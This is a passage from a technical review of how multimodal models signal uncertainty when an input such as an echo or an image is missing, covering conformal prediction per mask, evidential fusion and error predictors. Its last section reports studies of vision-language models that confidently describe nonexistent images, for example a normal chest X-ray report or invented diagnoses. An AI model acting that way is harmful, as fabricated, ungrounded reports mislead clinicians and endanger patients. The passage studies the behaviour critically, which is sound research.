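Some fusion methods follow a version of the rule by construction. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) represents each modality as a normal distribution over hidden variables and adds up the precisions (the inverses of the variances). The paper proves that removing a modality never reduces the combined variance, provided the weights of the others stay fixed. The variance doesn't depend on whether the modalities agree. But it describes the hidden variables, not the final answer, so confidence in the answer can still rise, as it does for the patient at 44%.

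Methods that combine opinions instead of normal distributions have had trouble when the opinions conflict. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) proves that its fusion rule never increases uncertainty when another opinion is added, and presents this as an advantage. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) objects that a contradiction between two confident opinions suggests at least one is unreliable, and averages the evidence instead. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) points out that averaging two confident opinions can still give low uncertainty when they contradict each other. The evidence from the 150 patients supports the critics' view that adding an input should sometimes increase uncertainty when inputs conflict.

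### Conflict between inputs as a warning

Liu and colleagues use networks with one output for video, one for optical flow and one for both together. They found that low confidence in the combined output often accompanies errors. They use the term "confidence degradation" for cases where the combined output has lower confidence than at least one of the single-input outputs.

Wrong answers showed this more often than right ones on all four datasets: by 32.4% on HMDB51 (clips from films and YouTube), 23.1% on EPIC-Kitchens, 52.4% on HAC (people, animals and cartoon characters) and 22.0% on Kinetics-600. Liu and colleagues call these figures "increases" but do not say whether they are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative, an increase of 22% could be a rise from 40% to 49%, which would be a weak signal.

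Their explanation is that the inputs often conflict when the model is wrong, which lowers the combined confidence. They add a loss that discourages the pattern. For two modalities it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\ \mathrm{Conf}_1 - \mathrm{Conf}) + \max(0,\ \mathrm{Conf}_2 - \mathrm{Conf})\right]$$

where Conf is the combined confidence and the others belong to the single outputs. This is nearly the same penalty as Ma and colleagues', and it seems odd to train a network out of a useful warning sign. Liu and colleagues argue that the ordinary classification loss prevents the combined confidence from rising when the answer is wrong. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is then to make the overconfident single output less confident.

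Their measurements fit this account. On HMDB51, the loss lowered the average combined confidence in wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.63, while confidence in right answers rose from 0.95 to 0.96. On EPIC-Kitchens, confidence in wrong answers fell much less, from 0.73 to 0.69.

Training also uses artificial conflicts created by feature swapping. This exchanges a block of 32 to 256 consecutive numbers between the video and flow embeddings, and moves part of the label from the true class to an extra "outlier" class. When 128 numbers are exchanged, each class gets half of the label. The network learns to be less confident about such mixtures, and the extra class isn't used at test time.

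The table compares the full method with plain softmax confidence. Lower is better for both measures.

| Dataset | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, full method | AURC, softmax | AURC, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 52.1% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.8% | 71.6% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| HAC | 66.7% | 39.4% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Kinetics-600 | 61.3% | 55.9% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

The large gain on HAC rests on few errors. The percentages and accuracies are consistent with 39 test errors before, 26 of them unflagged, and 33 after, 13 of them unflagged. On HMDB51, the loss alone lowered FPR95 to 44.0% and feature swapping alone lowered it to 46.2%, so each achieves most of the reduction by itself.

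It seems reasonable to infer that conflict between modalities makes some errors loud, and that losing a modality removes the warning. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because their models always had every input. It does happen in the example with 1,000 patients. The model never refers anyone, because an ejection fraction above 40% is always the more likely answer, so it misses 100 patients with or without the echo. With both inputs, a monitor that flags confidence below 80% flags 150 patients and catches 60 of the 100 errors. Without the echo, the model's confidence is 90% for every patient, so the monitor catches none of the errors.

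The silent rate of Bui and colleagues would not include this change, because no decision changes and so there are no induced failures. The 60 patients were already getting the wrong decision, but they no longer get a second look. To catch this, developers would need to count the errors that lose their flag when an input is removed, as well as induced failures.

Training may reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues' loss function lowered the video output's average confidence in its wrong answers from 0.77 to 0.46 on HMDB51, but only from 0.70 to 0.66 on EPIC-Kitchens. If optical flow were missing and the system used the video output alone, its errors on HMDB51 should be easier to flag. This evidence is only suggestive, because confidence in right answers may also have fallen.

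A conflict between inputs is a useful warning only if the model reacts to it, and many models that take text, images and sound don't. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that such models rarely check whether their inputs agree, and that they give confident accounts even when most inputs are corrupted. Across ten models in *C³PO* (2026), 86% to 95% of failures came from relying on one modality and ignoring the others. For these models, losing an input may remove little warning, because conflicts produced little warning even when every input was present.

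Damaged inputs can be a problem too. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scrambled text, added noise to images and cut out sound, while keeping all three inputs present. When the images were very noisy, all 14 models they tested were less accurate with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, perhaps because mildly damaged text still looks trustworthy. These accuracy figures don't show how confident the models were in their wrong answers. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) found that weighting each modality by its confidence didn't help when one degraded. On Reddit posts about climate, the error rate when the text input failed was 45% with or without this weighting, because confidence for the damaged text stayed high. Weighting by a separate measure of competence lowered the error rate to 31%.

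### Ranking the error instead of the confidence

Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, apply the ranking to the model's error. Their model has a separate network for each modality and a gating network that decides how much weight each one gets. A missing modality gets a weight of zero, and the weights of the rest still add up to one. During training, they add the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Loss}(x_S) - \mathrm{Loss}(x_T)\right)$$

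which is positive when the model does worse with more modalities. Because the loss depends on the true answer, the network gains nothing by becoming more confident in a wrong one.

This ranking also fails for 130 of the 1,000 patients, even when the model is correct. The correct model is closer to the truth with the ECG alone for the 90 patients who have a good ejection fraction but an abnormal-looking echo, and for the 40 who have a low ejection fraction but a normal-looking echo.

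Li and colleagues tested the penalty on BraTS 2018, a set of brain scans on which the model marks the tumour. Each patient has four types of MRI scan, which gives 15 possible combinations with at least one scan present. They call a result counterintuitive if the model marks the tumour better with fewer scans. For the tumour core, such results occurred in 30.9% of comparisons without the penalty and 28.2% with it. For the whole tumour, they occurred in less than 4% of comparisons either way.

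They also compared their penalty with Ma and colleagues' confidence penalty in the same model. The table gives the static calibration error, averaged over the 15 combinations. This error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each class.

| Training | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking penalty | 13.40% | 11.01% | 7.11% |
| Penalty on confidence | 14.80% | 11.58% | 6.81% |
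| Penalty on error | 13.21% | 10.83% | 5.65% |

The confidence penalty made calibration worse for two of the three regions, while the error penalty improved it slightly for two and clearly for one. On the more common expected calibration error, which pools the classes, both penalties did about equally well (3.17% and 3.15% for the enhancing tumour, against 3.34% with neither penalty). The evidence for ranking the error is therefore modest, and it comes from 57 validation patients.

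The averages also don't show how calibration changes as scans are removed, which matters most here. A model could be well calibrated with four scans and badly overconfident with one, and still have a low average calibration error over all 15 combinations.

### When one confident modality overrides the rest

Including a modality can also make a model's answer worse. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, use "modality sabotage" for cases in which one modality is confidently wrong and makes the combined answer wrong too. They studied emotion recognition in video clips by giving two small language models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini, the transcript, a description of the voice and a description of the face, first separately and then together. For each of these inputs, the model proposed emotions with confidence scores, and the software added up the scores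 to choose an answer.

Zhang and colleagues define potential sabotage as a wrong answer from one modality with a confidence of at least 70%. They call the sabotage successful if the combined answer is the same wrong one. This match doesn't prove that the modality caused the error, since other modalities may have supported the same emotion, so they analyse only potential sabotage. Their rates are therefore upper bounds on the harm. Potential sabotage came most often from audio, and text contributed most to correct answers.

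The models also rated the quality of each input, but these ratings were evidently a poor guide to which inputs to trust. Weighting the scores by them mostly didn't help, and on clips from a television sitcom it lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues say that fusion can fail "silently" in this way, meaning that accuracy figures don't show which modality was responsible. A confidence monitor might still detect the failure. Suppose "angry" gets 95 points from the voice, "sad" gets 45 from the transcript and "neutral" gets 40 from the face. If we leave out the joint answer, "angry" wins with 95 of 180 points, or 53%, and a monitor that requires 70% flags the clip. If the transcript and the face are missing, "angry" gets all the points and the clip passes.

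### Which studies count silent failures

Only Bui and colleagues count silent failures after removing a modality, and so far only on synthetic data. The others measure something related.

| Study | Closest measure to a silent rate | Inputs during that measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Share of induced failures far from the threshold | One modality removed |
| Ma and colleagues | How often confidence rises | Modalities removed or replaced by noise |
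| Li and colleagues | Average calibration error | All combinations of present and missing scans |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of errors that go unflagged (FPR95) | All present |
| Zhang and colleagues | Confident errors by single modalities | All present |

FPR95 does count unflagged errors, but Liu and colleagues calculate it only with complete inputs. Studies of missing modalities rarely measure even calibration. Moayedikia reviewed methods for handling missing modalities and found none that checked whether confidence stays calibrated when an input is absent, though Li and colleagues do measure this. Ma and colleagues are closest to having the data for a rate of silent failures, since they run their test cases with and without modalities and know the correct labels. They would only need to choose a confidence cutoff and count the cases where removing a modality turns a right answer wrong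 but confidence stays above the cutoff.

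## Signals that take the missing input into account

The software can usually detect a missing input, because the presence mask records it. A hospital could therefore send every patient without an echo to a human reviewer, and no failure caused by a missing echo would be silent. This rule is hard to improve on when inputs are rarely missing. If one patient in fifty lacks an echo, it adds at most 2% of patients to those already being reviewed, and it requires no statistics.

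Where inputs are often missing, the same rule flags most cases. In the records that Bui and colleagues used, 73% of the echo studies of patients with an ECG on file had no ECG from within 24 hours, and the rule would send all of these to review. A clinic without a scanner would review every patient, just as it would without a model. In the invented population from earlier sections, it would review 1,000 patients to find about 106 with an ejection fraction of 40 or less.

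The mask can also be wrong. If the software only checks whether a file arrived, it counts a blank video or a dead sensor that sends zeros as present. Inaccurate time stamps can cause errors too. Bui and colleagues mention that the clocks behind their ECG records are known to be off, so an ECG from the right day can fall outside the pairing window.

A missing input can do a lot of damage if nobody records that it is missing. In the invented example with a centred echo, zeros make the estimate 55 + 1.4x, which is within 5 points of 55 for practically every patient. A margin monitor with κ = 5 then flags nobody, and the model silently misses all 106 patients. Checking each input's content, for example for a flat trace or an unchanging video, would catch the simplest of these cases.

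### A flag width for each presence mask

A monitor can use the mask to set the minimum margin a decision needs to pass. In the invented population, the best ECG-only prediction is 55 + 6x, and when it equals 48.75, the resulting decision is wrong one time in five.

Suppose a hospital wants to flag every decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the residuals are normally distributed, the chance is 10% when the margin is 1.28 times their standard deviation. That standard deviation is about 5.1 points with both inputs, so κ should be 6.5. It rises to 10.4 points with only the ECG, so κ should be 13.3.

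| | Both inputs, κ = 6.5 | ECG only, κ = 6.5 | ECG only, κ = 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients referred or reviewed | 22% | 8% | 39% |
| Share of patients at 40 or less who are referred or reviewed | 93% | 27% | 74% |

The middle column shows the results if developers choose κ in tests with both inputs and never change it. The wider setting catches almost three times as many patients with a low ejection fraction, but it still misses a quarter of them and sends 39% of all patients to referral or review. The missed patients' ECGs look ordinary, and since 55 + 6x already uses all the information in x, no other rule based on x would find more of these patients with the same number of reviews.

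Setting κ separately for each mask helps because it changes how patients with different masks rank against each other. The ranking among patients with the same mask stays the same. Suppose half of the patients have both inputs and half have only an ECG. With the two widths above, the monitor flags 29% of all decisions and misses 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. With a single κ of 10.8, it flags the same number but misses 23, because it flags too many decisions for patients with both inputs, whose estimates are reliable at that distance, and too few for patients with only an ECG.

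Like the error formula behind them, these widths assume roughly normal errors and no remaining shift from the zeros.

### Conformal prediction for each mask

Conformal prediction gets the widths directly from past errors, without assuming any particular distribution. Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, applies it separately to each presence mask. For a model that outputs one number, the simplest version works as follows:

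1. Train the model and fix everything about it, including how the software fills a missing input.
2. Set aside calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training or tuning. For each mask h, take the n_h calibration cases with that mask and compute the size of each error, |y − f|.
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 5%. Sort the n_h errors from smallest to largest and let q_h be the one in position ⌈(n_h + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there is no such position, q_h is infinite.
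4. For a new patient with mask h, report the interval from f − q_h to f + q_h.

The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in [f - q_h,\ f + q_h] \,\big|\, \text{mask} = h\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it would be if they were all drawn at random from one population. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n_h + 1 errors, so it exceeds q_h at most a share α of the time. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces wide intervals.

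A monitor can flag every patient whose interval contains 40, which is the same as setting κ to q_h. If a wrong decision goes unflagged, the true value must lie outside the interval, so at most a share α of the patients with a given mask can have an unflagged wrong decision. This limit on silent failures holds for any model, but it can be loose. In the invented population, intervals with 80% coverage give a κ of 13.3 for the ECG alone. The limit is then 20% of patients, but only 2.7% have an unflagged wrong decision. With 95% coverage, the interval extends 20.4 points on each side, and the monitor flags 81% of all patients.

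#### Coverage with an input removed

Azizi tested the method on apartment rents in Switzerland, prices of second-hand goods (Mercari), the popularity of pet photos (Pawpularity) and people's ages (IMDB-WIKI). Each dataset combines a table of ordinary variables with text, images or both. He trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables of numbers, on complete data, then replaced the text or image embeddings with zeros. He compared three ways of choosing the interval width to reach 95% coverage: using errors on complete cases, errors pooled over all the masks with something missing, or errors from the matching mask.

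| Dataset | Missing | Coverage, complete cases | Coverage, pooled | Coverage, matching mask | Increase in width, complete to matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | Text | 90.7% | 96.6% | 94.2% | 21% |
| Rents | Images | 86.6% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 41% |
| Rents | Both | 79.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% | 71% |
| Mercari | All but the table | 93.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 13% |
| Pawpularity | All but the table | 93.8% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 14% |
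| IMDB-WIKI | Text | 95.0% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 1% |
| IMDB-WIKI | Images | 75.9% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 123% |
| IMDB-WIKI | Both | 75.8% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 125% |

The largest improvement in coverage is 19.5 percentage points, on IMDB-WIKI when only the table is left. Before the correction, about one interval in four missed the true age, though the intervals were exactly as wide as for complete cases. The text contributes almost nothing on this dataset, so losing it needs no correction. A single width pooled across all cases with a missing input is twice as wide as necessary when the text is missing, but still too narrow when the images are missing.

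Recalibration restores the intervals' coverage but doesn't change the predictions. If replacing the missing input with zeros raises every estimate by 13 points, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 14, a 95% interval has to extend about 36 points on each side of the estimate. Subtracting the 13 points first reduces this to 27. In a monitor, the narrower intervals lead to many fewer flags, so it makes sense to correct a shift before calibrating.

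#### How many cases each mask needs

At 95% coverage, each mask needs at least 19 calibration cases. With 19, the position in step 3 is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q_h is the largest error. With 18, the position doesn't exist and the interval is infinite. The monitor then flags everyone with that mask, which at least doesn't hide the uncertainty.

Nineteen cases satisfy the guarantee but give an unreliable width, because the 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 19 cases, one hospital in ten would have a true coverage below 89%. With 99 cases, that threshold rises to about 92%. Moayedikia recommends around 100 calibration cases per mask. Two modalities have three possible non-empty masks, but five have 31, which would take about 3,100 cases. He suggests grouping similar masks when data run short, though the guarantee then holds only for the group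 as a whole.

Developers can reuse each complete case for every mask by hiding different inputs, as Azizi did. However, patients whose inputs are actually missing may differ from those whose inputs were hidden. Bui and colleagues set aside 10% of their heart patients for validation, or roughly 120 studies. That would be barely enough for calibration, and only if nobody had used those studies to tune the model.

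The model itself has a similar problem with rare masks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness*, point out that a single prediction rule fitted to all patients minimises the average error but may not be the best rule for any one mask. A separate rule for each mask has little data to learn from when the mask is rare. They compromise by first learning, without labels, which part of each input reflects information common to all the modalities and which part is specific to one. They then fit a preliminary rule on all patients, using only the parts that the mask provides, and correct it with the patients who have that mask. A patient with only an ECG can therefore help improve the rule for patients with only an echo. In their tests, the method helped most when a mask was rare and its best rule differed noticeably from the others.

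#### What coverage doesn't promise

Coverage of 95% is an average over all patients with the same mask. In the invented population, the ECG-only interval covers exactly 95% of patients overall, but only 62% of those whose true ejection fraction is 30% and 13% of those at 20%. Patients near the average are almost always covered, which keeps the overall figure at 95%. Intervals are most often wrong for the people with the weakest hearts, because shrinkage pulls their estimates up towards 55.

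More data wouldn't fix this. Azizi and Moayedikia both cite proofs that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual set of inputs without further assumptions about the data. Developers can calibrate separately for smaller groups, such as age bands within a mask, if they define the groups in advance and each has enough cases. They can't do this for patients with an ejection fraction of 30%, because nobody can identify those patients without an echo.

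The guarantee also fails if the calibration cases differ from the cases met in use. Moayedikia quotes a bound showing that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If the target is 90% and the distance is 0.15, coverage could be as low as 75%. He doesn't measure the loss in practice, because his calibration and test cases come from the same source. Azizi doesn't measure it either. A hospital that calibrates on inpatients and then uses the intervals in a screening clinic couldn't rely on the guarantee.

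### Disagreement between single-modality predictors

If developers train a separate predictor for each modality, a monitor can compare the answers. Azizi measures disagreement as the standard deviation d of these predictions, which for two predictors is half the distance between them. An echo predictor at 35% and an ECG predictor at 55% give a d of 10 points. He then widens the interval when disagreement is high:

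$$f \pm q\,\sqrt{1 + \gamma d^2}$$

The constant γ comes from separate tuning data, and q comes from calibration as before, so the overall coverage guarantee still holds.

When every input is present, disagreement carries some information about errors. In the third of cases with the most disagreement, ordinary intervals had an average coverage of 92.3%. The formula raised this to 93.7%, and calibrating that third separately raised it to 94.8%. The reductions in width elsewhere were small. Intervals became narrower in 39 of 60 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and became wider in 8. The average width fell by 3.5% for rents and didn't change for Mercari.

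With one modality left, there is only one prediction, so the standard deviation is zero. The formula treats this as perfect agreement and produces the narrowest interval it can. A monitor that used d alone would therefore report the least uncertainty for the patients with the least information. Azizi warns that values of d aren't comparable between masks, and he uses it only where the set of inputs is fixed. He handles missing inputs with the separate calibration.

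Agreement can also be misleading when several inputs remain. Predictions from two camera angles of the same echo tend to be wrong together, so a small d between them is weak evidence that either is right.

### Evidence that drops out with its input

In the method of Moayedikia, each modality contributes an amount of evidence for each possible answer, and a missing modality contributes none. Let K be the number of possible answers and e_k the evidence for answer k, which can't be negative. The probability of answer k and the vacuity u, a measure of how little evidence there is, are

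$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j e_j + K}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j e_j + K}$$

With no evidence at all, every answer has the same probability and u is 1. Two sources a and b combine by Dempster's rule, which in this setting reduces to

$$e_k = e_k^a + e_k^b + \frac{e_k^a\, e_k^b}{K}$$

If b is missing, its evidence is zero and the result is the evidence from a alone, so the software doesn't need to fill in a value for b at this step.

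Take an invented patient and two answers, "low" and "not low". The ECG provides 1 unit of evidence for "low" and 4 for "not low", which gives a 71% probability of "not low" and a vacuity of 0.29. The echo provides 12 units for "low" and none for "not low". Together they give 19 units for "low" and 4 for "not low", so the probability of "low" is 80% and the vacuity falls to 0.08. If the echo goes missing, the vacuity rises back to 0.29. The example also has the weakness that critics of such fusion rules point out: the two inputs contradict each other, and yet the vacuity is lower than for either alone. (The full method adds evidence from the fused inputs as well, and trains with modality dropout.)

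Vacuity isn't calibrated, so Moayedikia adds conformal prediction for each mask. For a classifier, the output is a set of answers instead of an interval. A target of 90% means the set contains the right answer for at least 90% of cases with that mask. He compared this with using a single threshold for all masks, and tested both on three datasets: handwritten digits paired with spoken ones (AVMNIST), the sentiment of video clips (CMU-MOSEI) and humour in talks (UR-FUNNY).

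| Dataset | Single threshold, all inputs | Single threshold, some missing | Per mask, all inputs | Per mask, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | 89.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| CMU-MOSEI | 87.9% | 94.3% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| UR-FUNNY | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Coverage also stayed close to the target for each individual mask, ranging from 88.1% to 90.7% on CMU-MOSEI and from 87.7% to 92.2% on UR-FUNNY. The evidential method did not measurably reduce accuracy.

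The single threshold on AVMNIST covered 74% of the test cases. A threshold calibrated on the same mixture of masks as the test cases would have covered about 90% overall, so the calibration cases must have had a different mixture, and were probably complete. Moayedikia's explanation, that one threshold has to average over different masks, therefore can't fully account for the failure. The comparison mainly shows that a threshold set on complete inputs can't be trusted when an input is missing. Azizi's pooled widths are a better test of averaging over masks, and they also miss the target, though by less.

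The sets are large, with an average of 5.65 of the 10 digits, and 1.72 of the 2 possible answers on UR-FUNNY. If none of the UR-FUNNY sets is empty, 72% contain both answers and so don't choose between them. These sets always include the right answer, so all the errors fall among the other 28%. Since about 10% of all sets miss the right answer, roughly 35% of the single-answer sets are wrong. A monitor that flags every set with two answers would send nearly three quarters of cases to a human, and about a third of the rest would still be silent failures. This is compatible with 90% coverage, because calibration can't raise the underlying model's accuracy, which is only 58%.

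Vacuity rises when an informative input is missing. On AVMNIST it averages 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with only the image and 0.37 with only the sound. On UR-FUNNY it is below 0.1 whenever the text is present and about 0.19 otherwise. But these are averages for each mask, and a monitor could look up a mask's average error without a vacuity score. To be useful, vacuity would have to separate right from wrong decisions among patients with the same mask, and the averages don't show whether it does. The level of vacuity is also a poor guide to accuracy. With all inputs on UR-FUNNY, vacuity is 0.065, which corresponds to about 29 units of evidence, but the model is right only 61% of the time on a question with two answers.

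Moayedikia's conformal score adds a multiple of the vacuity to the score of every answer, and the set includes only answers whose score is low enough. Among cases with the same mask and probabilities, those with less evidence therefore get smaller sets, when we would want them to get larger ones. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score, but a monitor based on set size would work better without this effect.

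### Trying out plausible values of the missing input

A monitor can estimate whether the missing input would have changed a prediction, instead of how uncertain the prediction is. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2026) built a model called PRIMO for this purpose in *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling*. PRIMO uses a short list of numbers, z, to represent what a missing echo would contribute to the answer, rather than trying to reconstruct the echo itself. It learns from complete and incomplete cases which values of z are plausible for a given ECG.

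In use, the software draws many values of z, computes a prediction for each, and averages them to get the final answer. The spread of the predictions is the signal:

$$\mathcal{V} = E_z\big[\mathrm{TVD}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z),\ \bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here p̄ is the average prediction and TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between two probabilities. Suppose seven of ten draws give one patient a 90% probability of a healthy heart and three give 20%. The average is 69% and 𝒱 is 0.29. For a second patient, all ten draws give 69%, so the average is the same but 𝒱 is zero. Ordinary confidence is the same for both patients, but an echo would probably settle the question for the first and make no difference for the second. Knowing this is more useful to a clinic rationing scans than a warning that both predictions are uncertain.

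A monitor can also use the draws to estimate how often the missing input would change the decision. For the patient in the invented population with an ECG-only prediction of 48.75, about 17% of plausible echoes would bring the estimate with both inputs to 40 or lower. The monitor could flag every patient for whom this share exceeds, say, 10%. Of the signals here, this share comes closest to predicting induced failures.

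It misses errors that the model would make even with the input. For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, no plausible echo changes the decision, and 𝒱 is only 0.09, yet the decision is wrong for 100 of them.

In tests on AV-MNIST, a similar set of written and spoken digits, 𝒱 averaged 0.57 when the image was missing and 0.37 when the sound was missing. This is consistent with the accuracy of models given only one input, which is 40% for sound and 64% for images. PRIMO was 1 to 3 points less accurate than models built for the available inputs. Madaan and colleagues also tested PRIMO on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, using only facts such as age and chronic conditions and leaving out the hourly measurements. For respiratory disease, 𝒱 was high for most patients, and accuracy was 55% without the measurements and 66% with them. For cancers, 𝒱 was low, and accuracy was 91.4%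 with or without the measurements.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the measurements aren't needed to predict cancer. That may be right, since the chronic conditions include metastatic cancer. But the model without measurements had practically the same accuracy in all five training runs, which would also happen if it gave nearly every patient the most common answer. Such a model wouldn't react to different values of z either, so its 𝒱 would be low even for patients it gets wrong.

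The signal depends on how well the model has learned the distribution of z. If that distribution is too narrow, every draw looks alike and the monitor flags nothing. Madaan and colleagues say that checking the estimates for single cases is an open problem, because in use the missing input and often the true answer are unavailable. In testing, however, developers could hide an input they have, flag the cases where the draws disagree, and count how many of the decisions that change when the input is restored were flagged. A hospital also can't add PRIMO to a model it already has, because the sampling is part of training.

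### Predicting errors from past errors

A second model can learn to recognise the cases that the main model gets wrong. In *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, Bonnier (2025) runs a trained classifier on validation cases and labels each answer right or wrong. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then learns to predict these labels from the classifier's fused embedding and output probabilities. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of similar validation cases and returns the share of errors in that group. The average of these shares is the estimated chance that the new answer is wrong.

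He compared the forest with nine other scores on seven datasets, six combining tables with text and one combining text with images, using several classifier designs for a total of 26 combinations. The forest had the highest AUROC for separating right from wrong answers in 15 of them, and its average rank was 1.6, compared with 3.4 for plain softmax confidence. These ranks exaggerate the difference, because the forest's AUROC was on average only 0.014 higher than that of softmax confidence. Its largest gains were nearly 0.05, for example from 0.838 to 0.886 for one classifier on *kick*, a dataset of tables and text.

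Two scores that measure only how unfamiliar a case looks did badly, coming eighth and tenth on average. The size of a conformal prediction set also did badly, with an average rank of 5.9, well behind softmax confidence. A coverage guarantee evidently doesn't make a score good at picking out individual errors.

All of these tests used complete inputs. A forest trained on complete cases has no examples of embeddings with a blank echo, so its estimate for such a case could be as unreliable as the prediction it is meant to check. The natural remedy is to also run the classifier on the validation cases with inputs hidden, and to give the forest the presence mask. The forest could then learn, for instance, that estimates near 50% are usually right with both inputs but wrong one time in six without the echo. This would in effect set a flag width for each mask, adjusted to the kind of patient. Nobody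 seems to have tested this yet, and the forest would need enough errors for each mask to learn from, which 120 validation studies would hardly provide. Bonnier hasn't tested the method on shifted data or high-stakes tasks either, so the forest could fail along with the model when the patients change.

An error predictor needs some access to the embeddings, which a commercial product may not give, but it doesn't need access to the main model. Lafon et al. (2025) show this in *ViLU* with a predictor that uses only the image and text embeddings to estimate whether a model that matches images with text has failed.

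## Vision-language models that answer without the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer as text. The answer may be a diagnosis, a licence plate number or a page of description, so there's no single decision threshold and no margin to measure. A monitor has to work from the text. When the image is missing, a wrong answer is loud if the response mentions this and silent if the response describes an image that nobody supplied.

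In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a response a mirage when the model answers as if it had an image it was never given. They distinguish this from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it does have. In one example, they asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray but attached no X-ray. It returned a report in the usual format, with clear lungs and a heart of normal size, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

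### How often models describe a missing image

To measure how often models answer without the image, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions without any images and without mentioning that anything was missing. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

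The models were the leading ones of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Benchmark researchers often instruct models to base all statements on the visual evidence. With this instruction, most of the models described nonexistent images 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is an image, which may be why it didn't lead them to notice that the evidence was missing.

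The models produced fewer mirages in their chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that other software uses. This difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". This is a problem for automated systems, which use APIs and may well send a fixed prompt that mentions an image even when the upload failed.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent ECG, brain MRI, chest X-ray, pathology slide and photo of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but Gemini named a disease much more often. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. In the hypothetical heart example, by contrast, a model without the echo makes predictions closer to the average patient. An invented heart attack will probably make a doctor look at the real ECG, so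 a reassuring mirage, such as GPT-5's report of clear lungs, may be more dangerous.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training minimises a loss that measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. The best model that never uses the image has a higher loss than the best model that does, by

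$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 95% of the questions about a collapsed lung have the answer "no", the image can lower the average loss by at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. The model therefore gains little from using the image when the question makes the answer predictable.

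Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should do with one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. This is much like filling in the average echo. It could also explain the serious diagnoses, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. (The prompt's request for a "final diagnosis" may have contributed too.)

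The remedy resembles training with modality dropout, except that the model learns to decline to answer instead of making its best guess from the remaining input. In an earlier training stage, the model learned to match questions with their images. It was then given each training question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response in the last three cases was to decline.

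Across ten open models, some trained with several random seeds, the share of black or wrong images that led to mirages fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% afterwards. Mirages for black images disappeared. Most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the same type as the correct one, such as another patient's X-ray.

The training also makes the models sometimes decline to answer when the image is fine. For one model, this happened with 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random seed. Even a 10% rate would be a nuisance in practice, because if one image in a hundred is missing, there would be about ten needless refusals for every missing image.

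### Right answers without the image

A mirage can contain the right answer, which isn't a failure but is still ungrounded, because it doesn't rest on the evidence it describes. This is worrying because the model may give the next patient the same answer even if their image shows something else.

Models often answer benchmark questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without images, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio is somewhat misleading because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting this from both scores shows that the model kept 57% of its advantage over chance.

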